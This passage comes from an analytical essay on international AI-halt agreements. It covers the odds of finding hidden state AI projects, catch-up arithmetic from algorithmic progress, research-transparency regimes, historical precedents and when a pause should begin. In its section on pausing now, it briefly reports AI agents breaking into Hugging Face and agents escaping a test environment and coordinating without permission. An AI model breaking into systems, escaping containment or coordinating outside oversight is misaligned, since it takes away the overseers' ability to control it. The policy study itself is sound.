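| 10% | 19% | 41% | 65% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |
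| 30% | 51% | 83% | 97% |

If a hidden project has a 20% chance of being found each year, it will probably stay hidden for two years but be found within five. Whether a 67% chance of discovery over five years would deter a government depends on how much it stood to gain and lose.

The historical cases suggest a rate somewhat below 20% a year. Other countries made four discoveries after a total of about 30 years of concealment, or about 13% a year. At that rate they would find about half of all hidden projects within five years and three quarters within ten. If we count Iran's enrichment programme as one case that began in 1985, the rate falls to about 7%, and they would find roughly 31% within five years and 52% within ten. With so few cases, these rates are only rough guides, but they show that reaching 20% would require better detection than governments have usually managed.

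The formula also assumes that every project is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that half of them have a 40% chance of discovery each year and the other half have none. The average in the first year is still 20%, but governments would find only 46% of the projects within five years and 50% within ten. After that, nearly all the remaining projects are ones they can't find. Several years without a discovery are therefore less reassuring than the table implies, unless inspectors keep adding new ways of looking.

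### Which pessimism the evidence supports

Good evidence supports pessimism about chip diversion. Smugglers have already moved hundreds of thousands of chips out of sight of the American government, and even the AI Futures Project, which assumes competent inspections, thinks China could probably hide a large number. Governments signing an agreement in the next few years should expect to miss some chips.

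The evidence that a hidden project would escape discovery is weaker. Secret programmes have lasted a decade or more, but mainly where inspectors were absent or could visit only sites the state had declared. Under an agreement with challenge inspections, protected whistleblowers and active intelligence services, a project with hundreds of staff and several hundred thousand chips would more likely than not be found within ten years. Finding it within two years, or having proof that would convince other governments, would be much less certain.

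We can't be as confident of finding a very small project, especially if AI systems did most of its work, because it would use little electricity and employ few people who might reveal it. The threat it posed would depend on what it could achieve with so few chips.

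## How fast could a hidden project advance?

In one branch of Plan A's scenario, nobody ever finds a hidden project in China that has about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. About half of the world's chips are used for AI research, so the project has about 1/200 of the computing power used for research elsewhere. One reader worked out from the branch that the project would build AI better than top human experts in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044.

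### Ten years for one year's work

Those dates puzzled the reader, who raised them in the AI Futures Project discussion. The halt takes full effect in 2030, when companies racing at full speed would have been about a year from superintelligence. The reader asked why the hidden project would need more than ten years to do one year's work, especially when everyone else had to publish their algorithms. Expert-level AI would also be an ordinary product by the late 2030s, so the project seemed to need only to get from there to superintelligence.

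One of the plan's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the hidden project has far too little of it. The author agreed that the project's speed also depends on how many algorithms leak to it.

Simple arithmetic supports the author, since 500,000 chips would need 200 years to do the computing that 100 million chips do in one. But research doesn't slow down in proportion to the number of chips. If the Plan A team's rule of a fivefold speed-up for every tenfold increase in compute also works in reverse, a project with a two-hundredth of the chips would take about 41 years to do one year of the larger project's work. Kokotajlo's rougher guess, which amounts to a square-root rule, gives 14 years, from 2030 to 2044.

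These calculations match the branch's date partly by luck, since they leave out borrowed methods and the team used a more detailed model. Still, they make a delay of more than ten years look unsurprising.

The team also comments that in the last stretch, the project would have to build its own expert-level systems rather than use the ones companies sell. Governments would monitor what customers did with those systems, so the project would find it very hard to use them for AI research without anyone noticing.

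The same comment puts the chance that such a project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10%, which accounts for the chance that somebody finds it first. If between a quarter and a half of hidden projects stay hidden for ten years, as the historical cases suggest, then a project that nobody finds would have roughly a 20 to 40% chance of reaching expert-level AI by 2040. This is a rough inference, but it shows that the 10% figure is low in large part because many projects would be found.

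### Catching up with a frozen frontier

The reader's point about published algorithms deserves a separate calculation. Imagine that the most advanced systems stay as they were when the deal began, and that the hidden project tries to match them with fewer chips. If the open projects had R times its compute, it needs methods that are R times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time it needs is

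t = ln R / ln g

If the project has a two-hundredth of the compute used for all the world's AI research, R is 200. But it might only need to match one company. According to the Plan A team, a hidden project would have about a thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, so the table gives both cases.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years to catch up from 200 times less compute | Years to catch up from 30 times less compute |
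|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Threefold | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 1.5-fold | 13.1 | 8.4 |

The yearly gain matters much more than the exact number of hidden chips. Cutting the gain from sixfold to 1.5-fold adds ten years in the first case. Halving the project's chips would add less than five months at sixfold gains and about 20 months at 1.5-fold gains.

Worn-out chips would lengthen these times. If a project lost a fifth of its chips each year and couldn't replace them, its effective computing power would be multiplied each year by only 0.8 times the efficiency gain. With sixfold yearly gains, three years would become 3.4, but with 1.5-fold gains, 13 years would become 29. If efficiency improved by less than 25% a year, the project's effective computing power would shrink. Slow algorithmic progress and a shortage of replacement chips would therefore delay a hidden project much more together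 than either would alone.

The calculation assumes that every new method reaches the project immediately and helps it as much as it helps a large company. It also covers only progress up to the old frontier. A project that got there would still have to do the remaining research needed to reach superintelligence, with few chips.

### How quickly methods improve

The threefold figure comes from the 2024 estimate that MIRI's draft treaty relies on. That estimate covers models from 2012 to 2023. More recent estimates are higher, but they measure different things.

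Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta trained models of different sizes with the same methods and data, so the differences between them show what extra compute is worth. The researchers wrote this as

C = k log F + b

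where C is a model's capability, F is the number of operations in its training, k is the value of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Their central estimate of k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), which is about six.

The estimate is very uncertain because k differed from one Llama family to another. It ranged from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. At fiftyfold, a project with a two-hundredth of the compute would catch up in 16 months, and with no improvement it never would. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold a year.

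They also calculated that, on their scale, the models of a developer whose training runs never grew would gain about 0.3 points a year from better methods, compared with 0.55 for the leading models. So a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could have improved its models a little over half as fast as the leading developers, provided it learned every new method.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure. It looks only at the models that reached a given capability level with the least training compute so far, and finds gains of 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a hidden project would make up a factor of 200 in 16 to 23 months.

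A critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that a few wasteful models had produced this result. Meta had trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, and xAI its Grok 3, with enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later developers could easily match them with much less. The critic expected the paper's method to give results similar to those of earlier work if those models were excluded. The critic agreed that followers catch up quickly with a wasteful leader, but distinguished this from how fast the best methods improve.

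How fast a hidden project could advance depends on how efficiently the leading companies were using their chips when the deal began. If they were using them carelessly, the project could match them quickly with existing methods, but if they were already efficient, it would have to wait for new ones.

Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), found that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. That is the cost of using a model, which also falls when chips get cheaper or developers train smaller models. The estimate is little help in judging how many chips a hidden project needs to train a new system, but it is useful for judging how many copies the project could run once it had one.

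Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He didn't give a yearly rate for the formula, but he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

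### Copying is cheap and research is expensive

Kaplan's figure undermines part of the catch-up calculation. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume for their 16-chip limit, a project with 500,000 H100s could perform that many operations in two or three days. Real training runs may use chips less efficiently, but even if the work took three times as long, the project could finish in about a week, without waiting for methods 200 times as efficient. If its staff had Anthropic's methods and data, they could train a model like those of 2026 almost immediately.

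A training run a hundred times as large, with 10^28 operations, would take them about eight months at the same rate, and perhaps two years in practice. They could attempt only a few such runs before their chips wore out.

The large ratio between open and hidden compute therefore matters less for the final training run than for the research that comes before it. Researchers need chips to test many ideas, including those that fail. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A hidden project faces the full 200-to-1 disadvantage if it has to discover its own methods, but it can skip the failed experiments if it can copy the methods that worked.

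A hidden project might not have to train a model from scratch. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone who downloaded them before the deal would still have them. A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion objected that Plan A doesn't take enough account of this, since newly published techniques might make those older models dangerously capable.

A hidden project could also use distillation if it could collect enough answers from a stronger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate because part of these models' ability comes from compute spent on someone else's system. Their sixfold figure therefore excludes gains from distillation, which a secret laboratory would have every reason to use.

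### How much would leak

The catch-up table assumes that everything leaks. Romeo Dean, who co-wrote Plan A, has estimated how much would actually leak under total research transparency and under two more secretive sets of rules. Under filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers work in isolation for long periods and send out only the safety information that the parties have agreed to release. Under algorithmic security, they send out almost nothing.

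| Rules | Progress in algorithms and data that leaks | Model weights that stay secret | All progress that hidden projects could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 99.9% | 7% |

Dean's own heading for the first column of figures says "defended", but his totals work only if the column shows what leaks. He assumes that half of all progress comes from algorithms and data and half from training compute. A project that steals a model's weights also gets the benefit of the compute that trained it. Under total research transparency, the share it can use is then

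0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 10% = 38.5%

If 67% were the share that stayed secret, the total would be about 21%, and leakage would be highest under the most secretive rules, at about 43%.

The even split between algorithms and compute reflects Plan A's policy of growing mainly through chips. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of current progress to algorithms. If their share were 70% and the leaks stayed the same, hidden projects could use about 50% of all progress under total research transparency and 10% under algorithmic security.

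Catching up takes much longer when leakage is only partial. Suppose that methods improve threefold a year and that a hidden project has a two-hundredth of the compute and invents nothing itself. If everything leaked, the project would catch up in 4.8 years. With Dean's leakage shares for algorithms and data, it would need about seven years under total research transparency, ten under filtered transparency and 34 under algorithmic security. If methods improved sixfold a year, these last three times would fall to 4.4, 6.3 and 21 years.

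All of Dean's percentages are judgements, and nobody has measured how much a secret laboratory learns from published work. If the 14% that escaped included the one idea that mattered most, the project would advance much faster than the average implies. It could also advance more slowly, because a team that reads about a method may need many months to make it work, and the calculation doesn't include that time.

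*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion about developers with little compute in an open market. Secret methods at the leading companies could slow these developers considerably, but the developers would eventually catch up unless shared progress across the field stopped completely. Total research transparency would keep shared progress going, while MIRI's ban on research is meant to bring it close to zero.

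### Do the gains carry over to fewer chips?

The other assumption is that a new method helps a small project as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this for the methods that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. An earlier study estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient to train over that period.

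The researchers took a small modern model, replaced one component at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to perform as well. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements they tested made the small model about eight times as efficient as the older kind of network. Even with a generous allowance for improvements they couldn't test, they put the total at less than 100-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

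Their explanation is that the most important improvements increase efficiency more in larger training runs. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that many language researchers used before it. The transformer was about eight times as efficient at a low level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. They extended the trend to the training runs of 2023 and estimated an advantage of about 350 times. The correction to developers' rule for scaling up models added another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gain the researchers could reconstruct.

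Gundlach and colleagues conclude that large developers have gained far more from new algorithms than small ones have. This supports one participant's claim in the AI Futures Project discussion that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, and seems to be good news about hidden projects.

But a state project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would have enough computing power to get the full benefit of every method in the study. The tests in which progress looked slow used around 10^15 or 10^16 operations, while the study's 2023 training runs used about 10^22. At Scher and colleagues' rate, 100 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in a day or two, and the project would have 5,000 times as much computing power. Dependence on scale is an obstacle to a criminal with a few chips, but it would hold back a large state project only if future methods paid off at sizes that the project could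 not reach.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, if a hidden project's compute stopped growing, its capabilities would eventually stop growing too, however good its algorithms became. But the paper also points out that researchers with a fixed amount of compute might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. A hidden team would have a strong reason to do the same.

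A team with few chips may also discard a method that looks unremarkable in small tests but is valuable in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use. A hidden team could avoid this problem by reading about the methods large companies had adopted, which is another reason copying takes far fewer resources than research.

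The study's largest models had only about 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so its figures for 2023 rely on extending a trend far beyond them. The study also ends before developers began training models to reason at length, which other researchers estimate helps about as much as using ten times the compute. Nobody has shown how much the methods of the past three years depend on scale.

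### When AI does the research

A hidden project that automated AI research could stop relying on other people's discoveries. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, examine whether AI systems could then improve themselves very quickly without more chips, as a hidden project's systems would have to.

Eth and Davidson describe a feedback loop. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, who improve the software further, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. The loop speeds up if doubling the research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, and fades if efficiency less than doubles. Eth and Davidson compared the past rate of software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that the loop would probably speed up. The first systems that could do all AI research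 might then produce far more advanced ones within months.

They identify two obstacles to rapid progress: a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments researchers can run at once, and training each new generation of systems could take months. They think more efficient algorithms might gradually ease both by reducing the computing that experiments and training runs need.

Both obstacles would be worse for a hidden project than for the leading developer that Eth and Davidson mainly have in mind. Its AI researchers would run on the same chips as its experiments, so adding researchers would leave less compute for testing their ideas. Suppose, as an illustration, that research speed depends equally on labour and experimental compute, rising with the square root of each. A hidden project with a two-hundredth of an open project's experimental compute would then need 200 times as much labour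 to keep up. If labour is a poorer substitute for experiments than this assumes, no amount of it would be enough.

Experience with today's systems suggests that extra labour speeds up AI progress less than one might expect. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineers at a leading company about 1.6 times as fast, but speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20%. Engineering is only part of the work, and progress also depends on experimental compute and larger training runs. Full automation would cover the rest of the work, but progress would still depend on compute and training runs.

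One of Plan A's authors allows for this slower pace. For an example project with 100,000 hidden chips, the author expected superintelligence within a few years of automated research, compared with two months after expert-level AI in an open race.

A hidden project would therefore probably spend most of its time reaching automated research. A state that entered the deal with a copy of an AI system that could automate research could skip that stage, and the catch-up calculation would be a poor guide to how long it needed.

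### A method that needs few chips

All these estimates assume that AI continues to develop roughly as it has. If Steven Byrnes is right that a new approach will need far less compute, the number of hidden chips hardly matters.

The human brain gives some reason to take this seriously. One commenter on Plan A put the brain's computing power at about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what a single H100 can do. By that estimate, 500,000 H100-equivalents could run 500,000 brain-sized systems at human speed, or 5,000 at a hundred times human speed, each completing 25 years of learning in three months. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain, and nobody knows the algorithm such a system would need.

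A sceptic who replied to Byrnes doubted that the right algorithm would be enough. A system that learns has to try things and find out whether they worked, and this can take a lot of resources from the start, so a team might be unable to do it in secret.

One of Plan A's authors replied to the commenter that methods which suddenly work with far less compute than the frontier have been rare. People have long thought about brain-like designs without success, which suggests that finding one is hard. Gundlach and colleagues provide some support for this view. They attribute 72% of the gain they reconstructed to the change from the LSTM to the transformer, so a new design did transform the field. But the transformer increased the advantage of developers with many chips. A design that removed that advantage would have the opposite effect from the most important precedent.

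The author also said that it would be more worrying if Plan A greatly increased the research that might lead to such a discovery. It may well do so from 2035, once expert-level AIs are at work. The author mentioned that advances in neuroscience might make a brain-like design easier to find, and some of what those AIs learned could help a hidden project. The lack of a breakthrough so far is therefore better evidence about the early 2030s than about the years after 2035.

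## Can algorithmic progress be held back for years?

A hidden project's speed depends heavily on how quickly methods improve elsewhere, so slowing that improvement would be valuable if governments could do it. They have several tools, some of which work against each other.

### Approving methods and rationing experiments

The most direct way to slow algorithmic progress is a list of approved training methods. MIRI proposes one for training runs of more than 10^22 operations. Developers would report each run to inspectors and hand over the code, and the inspectors would check, probably with software, that the code used only methods on the list. At first the list would cover every major method already in use, so anything else in the code would suggest forbidden research. Researchers could still invent a method on a few chips, but they could not use monitored chips to test whether it worked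 at scale, where the most valuable past methods proved their worth.

The list would not affect unmonitored chips. It would also cover methods more easily than data. A company could leave its code unchanged and still make its model more capable by training it on better examples. MIRI wants to restrict research on data too, but has not yet settled on a definition of the research it would restrict.

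Governments could also ration the computing power available for experiments. Rodriguez and Cox's list of policies from their interview with Kokotajlo includes a rule that companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research. In Plan A's scenario, about half of the world's AI chips are used for research before the deal, so this rule would cut research compute by a factor of 2.5. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Kokotajlo's rough guess implies, progress would slow by a factor of about 1.6. The Plan A team uses a steeper relationship between compute and speed, which gives a factor of 1.9. But in the scenario the world's stock of chips grows fivefold a year in the early 2030s, which would cancel the cut in about seven months. Governments would have to tighten the percentage every year or set the limit as a fixed number of chips.

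Even a fixed numerical limit might not achieve much. MIRI cites early research which found that developers had produced about two-thirds of recent innovations with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and that about two-thirds had taken fewer than 10^22 operations to test. Limits at those levels would have stopped only about a third of the innovations. A list of approved methods would at least keep developers from confirming the others in large training runs.

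### Auditors and secrecy

MIRI also suggests placing auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Under the agreement it proposes, OpenAI would stop creating new models and develop only products that use existing ones. A few American and Chinese auditors would work inside the company, with enough access to confirm this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission provides a precedent by keeping two inspectors at each nuclear power plant.

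Auditors could concentrate on a fairly small group of people. MIRI estimates that the top companies have about 5,000 technical staff and thinks the critical researchers probably number in the hundreds. The MIRI researcher who describes the scheme guesses that if the best 500 stopped, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate. The slowdown might last only a few years, because other people would learn to do the same work. The guess also depends on humans driving the research, which is becoming less true. MIRI warns that verification would be harder once AI systems can do the work themselves, which is one of its main reasons for wanting an agreement soon.

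Restrictions on publication would slow research by forcing each laboratory to rediscover what the others had found. In the AI Futures Project discussion, the critic who wanted criminal penalties for sharing AI knowledge would ideally also dissolve the companies and make it illegal to start or finance a new one, or to train new researchers. If companies are allowed to continue, though, those whose discoveries stay secret have more to gain from making them.

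### Taking the profit out of new methods

Total research transparency is meant to remove that gain. Companies would do their research on monitored campuses, separate from the data centres that serve customers. Model weights and some training data would stay in a database that no human could read. Code, prompts and the AIs' chains of thought would go into another, from which anyone could request material, and a public record would list everything that left the campus. Capping outgoing traffic at about one megabyte a second would make the weights slow to smuggle out but would hardly delay code, which is much smaller. Outsiders could also buy computing time on the campus to run their own experiments on the newest models.

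In Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra argues for this policy by drawing on her work at METR, which had recently questioned AI companies about the risk of losing control of their models. The evaluators had to explain in advance how each question was relevant to that risk. They could ask whether a model used neuralese, but not for a detailed description of a company's training process. The companies' lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group within METR could see all of them. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

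If AI research were fully transparent, outsiders could find dangers that nobody had thought to ask about. Competitors could also object as soon as somebody violated the spirit of a rule, so governments would not have to anticipate every loophole.

Romeo Dean thinks it is risky to rely on a single isolated regulator to decide which methods are dangerous, because those decisions require detailed technical judgement. He estimates that outsiders would get about 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions under total research transparency, 40% under filtered transparency, and almost none under algorithmic security. He thinks it might be worth giving up several years of slowdown to get better decisions.

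The policy would be hard to introduce. Cotra says governments would have to force the world's most powerful companies to give up extremely valuable intellectual property, and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system that relies on audits by outside organisations. Plan A also raises the concern that companies required to publish their test results would avoid safety tests that might embarrass them. Dean says companies would have little commercial reason to fund safety research that their competitors could use for free. He suggests subsidies, or letting a company that invents a safety technique release more capable models for a limited time.

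### Reasons to keep inventing

Openness slows research only if people do it mainly to profit from secrets. The podcast host questioned whether they do, citing DeepMind and the early OpenAI, which had to let researchers publish to attract them. According to the AI Futures Project discussion, Dean conceded that "the load-bearing part of the algorithmic slowdown" must come from regulation.

One participant objected that companies would still profit from being first. A company that releases a better product a few weeks before its competitors can win customers who stay with it, even if everyone soon has the same method. Dean himself expects companies to keep some interest in better models, because these enlarge the whole industry's market. Another participant expected companies to turn to research that only they could use because it depended on their own data or hardware. Plan A would encourage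 that, but it would also give companies a reason to argue that their most valuable work was not research and so did not have to be public.

Published methods could also improve models that developers have already released. Governments cannot withdraw a method once people have read it. One participant thought this counted against the whole policy, since people this uncertain about AI should prefer plans they can amend. Governments could end the policy later, but this would protect only discoveries made after that. Plan A therefore relies mostly on regulators to keep discoveries rare.

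### Small improvements and slow regulators

The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry doubted that regulators could do this, and illustrated the problem with an invented story. An Indian company publishes a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use, and a lenient Indian regulator approves it. Some academics feel that the model has also become smarter, although standard tests don't show it. They complain that the paper is too vague to reconstruct the method. The American regulator has only 200 staff and is also dealing with complaints about biased models, overly persuasive models and a data centre in the ocean that harms fish.

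By the time the Americans make any progress with the Indian regulator, European and American companies have probably copied the technique. No catastrophe has happened, so nobody starts a diplomatic dispute. A month later, researchers find signs that the technique may make models more inclined to scheme. The regulator takes another month to ask the president to intervene, while he is busy with a war in the Middle East.

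The participant concluded that regulation could not slow progress more than twofold, and that the companies and countries most willing to bend the rules would benefit. The twofold limit is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. But the story is a believable account of how enforcement could fail. Nobody in it breaks a clear rule, and each step seems too small to justify a crisis. A list of approved methods might not help, because the company changed its data.

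Plan A would have academics, competitors and foreign governments, as well as the 200 officials, read the research logs with help from AI systems. A company that wanted to hide an illegal training run could not predict what so many people would look for, so this is a good answer to deliberate concealment. In the story, however, outsiders notice the problem early, and the governments fail to act on it. A co-author has acknowledged that a version of the plan based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

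Harsher enforcement would also have drawbacks. According to Astral Codex Ten, governments have some ways to slow the improvement of chips and algorithms without much sacrifice, but stopping it entirely could require measures that seem authoritarian, or a general slowdown in economic progress.

### Who decides what to ban?

A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that it is incomplete because it explains how governments would monitor each other's chips and could destroy them, but barely explains how they would settle disagreements over which research to allow. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly little data. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban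 if America accepts one too.

The critic replies that countries sign agreements partly so that they don't have to settle every dispute by threats. The World Trade Organization, for example, has procedures meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. The critic asks whether, without similar procedures, the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The critic also suspects that such procedures would be hard to agree on, because China would tend to reject any that America liked, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

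One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and still thought it had chosen well. The author argued that governments would be better off than they are now even if they had to improvise case by case, because they could see each other's research. The author invited the critic to propose a better procedure and said the team would gladly adopt it. The critic responded that the lack of structure could stop governments from signing, since each would be giving its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy.

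In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo suggested modeling these negotiations on the Second World War, when American and Soviet staffs coordinated constantly even though their governments did not trust each other. He imagines hundreds of officials in Washington and Beijing in similar contact, with each country regulating its own companies. This would probably speed up decisions. But the wartime allies were fighting a common enemy, and neither had to ask the other to hold back its most profitable industry.

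Slow decisions are especially harmful under Plan A because new methods are published before governments rule on them. By the time the two leaders ban continual learning, a hidden laboratory has read the early results, and the ban restrains only the companies that obey it. MIRI's list would reverse the order by barring companies from using a new method in a large training run until inspectors had approved it, so a slow bureaucracy would hold progress back. Plan A could adopt such a list and keep new methods secret until governments had ruled on them, but the public would then have much less information for judging those rulings.

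### Earlier attempts to restrict knowledge

One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion said that America tried to control exports of cryptography in the 1990s and "failed completely". The controls did mostly fail to stop the knowledge from spreading. The government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. It readily allowed only weak versions, typically with 40-bit keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France broke one of these in about eight days. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spread abroad soon after he released it in 1991, and in 1995 he published its source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover. But the controls had some effect on products, since for much of the decade American companies sold weaker encryption abroad than they knew how to make. The government dropped most of the controls in January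 2000.

An earlier case shows how long secrecy can delay an idea when nobody leaks it. Between 1970 and 1974, mathematicians at the British intelligence agency GCHQ worked out public-key encryption, which lets people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. The agency kept their work secret until 1997, but by 1977 American academics had independently made the same discoveries, between two and six years after GCHQ.

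Nuclear secrecy has lasted much longer. American physicists began withholding papers on fission in 1940, and Congress put the secrecy into law in 1946. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped, inferred that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, and warned Stalin in 1942. Soviet spies obtained the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. In 1964, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no access to nuclear secrets to design a bomb, and they produced a credible design in about three years.

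Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Many governments chose not to build them, and those that tried found plutonium and highly enriched uranium much harder to get than a weapon design. The nuclear case is therefore a better argument for controls on chips than for controls on algorithms.

Biologists provide the best example of researchers agreeing to stop. In July 1974, a group of leading scientists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they might create dangerous microbes. Laboratories seem to have complied. The moratorium lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California replaced it with safety rules based on each experiment's risk. The moratorium left researchers free to publish, and it did not hold the field back for long. By 1978, Genentech and its partners had made human insulin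 in bacteria.

Competition had already strained the rules by then. In 1977, a University of California team racing to clone the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the authorities had not yet certified, and had to repeat the work with approved DNA. The moratorium had worked partly because few laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders had asked for it. AI companies would have far more money at stake and would have to hold back for years. None of these precedents shows governments slowing a whole field of profitable research for a decade.

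### If governments can only halve the pace

If regulation can at most double the time algorithmic progress takes, a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would become about 2.4-fold, and a threefold gain about 1.7-fold. The table repeats the earlier catch-up calculation at these lower rates, for a hidden project with 1/200 of the compute used for research elsewhere.

| Yearly gain without the slowdown | Years to catch up at full pace | Years at half pace | Years at half pace if a fifth of its chips fail each year |
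|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 3.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| Threefold | 4.8 | 9.6 | 16.2 |

The slowdown would gain three to five years, or more if the project could not replace its chips. Inspectors would also have longer to look for it. If they had a 13% chance of finding it each year, as the historical cases suggest, their chance of finding it before it caught up would rise from about a third to more than half at the higher rate of progress, and from about half to three-quarters at the lower rate.

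These gains assume that research would otherwise continue at today's pace. Under Plan A, companies would have many more chips in the 2030s and much more capable AI systems to help with research. If these would quadruple the pace of algorithmic progress without regulation, halving that pace would still leave it at twice today's. Assuming a sixfold yearly gain today, the hidden project would then catch up in about 18 months. Even if the underlying pace did not change, regulators would have to slow progress more than fourfold to bring a sixfold yearly gain down to 1.5-fold, the rate at which catching up takes 13 years.

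A twofold slowdown is therefore most useful early in an agreement, when inspectors are still tracing missing chips and people still do most of the research. It could not be relied on to keep a hidden project weak for a decade, so an agreement that had to last that long would depend more on finding the project or cutting off its chip supply.

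## How long the first pause should last and when it should begin

If regulators can at best halve the pace of algorithmic progress, governments can count on hidden projects staying weak for only a few years. Governments would have to decide how much of that time to spend with AI development completely halted, and at what stage to begin the halt. These choices are separate, since a government could halt development tomorrow for six months, or wait until AI systems match top experts and then halt it for ten years.

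### Pausing now

An immediate pause gained supporters in August 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects many of the arguments. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving said it was no longer rational for anyone at a leading laboratory to work on making AI more capable. He thought the situation had become dangerous enough for stopping alone to make sense, although most people assume that a company that does so loses. He also thought each person or company that stopped would make it easier for others to stop.

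Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause, and quoted their own promises. OpenAI, for example, said in 2025 that if its models reached a "critical" level of capability, it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards.

A more cautious open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asked only for the means to slow development later. Dean Ball, who signed it, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Mowshowitz did not yet agree with Irving, but he was less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

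Stopping early is especially useful if hidden projects are hard to find, because no state would yet have an AI system that could do AI research by itself, so none could take a copy into a secret laboratory. Scher and colleagues want the halt to begin before anyone builds such a system. They also warn that each year of delay makes verification harder, because chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

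The main objection, which Belrose raised, is that safety research on weak systems may teach little about strong ones. *Beliefs and state of mind into 2025* (2025) compares alignment with fundamental physics, where theorists have made little progress for decades because experiments have produced few surprises. Its author thinks extra years of alignment research before GPT-4 would have achieved little and might have entrenched some wrong ideas.

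That argument was stronger before 2026. Researchers can now study capable agents that escaped a test environment and coordinated with one another without permission, though they still can't study the systems that worry them most.

### Pausing when AI can do AI research

The same essay proposes starting the pause when AI makes AI researchers about ten times as productive, which its author expected between 2028 and 2032. It argues that the world should then stay at that stage for as long as it can, because AI would greatly help with alignment research and people would be studying systems close to the dangerous ones. Since the research would go so quickly, the author thinks one year might be enough and ten would be longer than ideal.

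*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes from the Plan A project, gives similar advice to a responsible company that leads its competitors by one to 12 months. The company should keep improving its models until they can automate both AI research and the safety research that has to continue alongside it. It should then stop and spend most of its lead on making those models trustworthy. Stopping earlier would use up the lead while the models were less helpful. According to the notes, having more time when it is most useful is worth some risk of losing control before the pause.

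The roadmap also gives reasons to depart from this rule. The company should stop sooner if its methods for controlling AI won't work at that level, or if its lead is large enough for two pauses. It could continue further if it could control smarter models and they would speed up safety research. But according to the notes, human understanding will probably limit that research by then, since people would have to check the smarter models' work.

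If American companies have poor security, they can slow down early and lose little of their lead over China. Chinese companies that progress mainly by obtaining American models and methods will slow down when American companies do. In that case, the roadmap suggests that American companies might advance only as fast as China could by itself.

MIRI would halt before AI can automate research, while the roadmap would halt just after. The difference is small for a company with a lead of a few months but large for governments that doubt they can find hidden projects. If a state already had an AI that could automate research when the halt began, it could hide a copy and skip most of the work that would otherwise take it years. Those governments should halt just before AI reaches that point, even though their safety researchers would have less capable assistants.

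### Pausing at expert level

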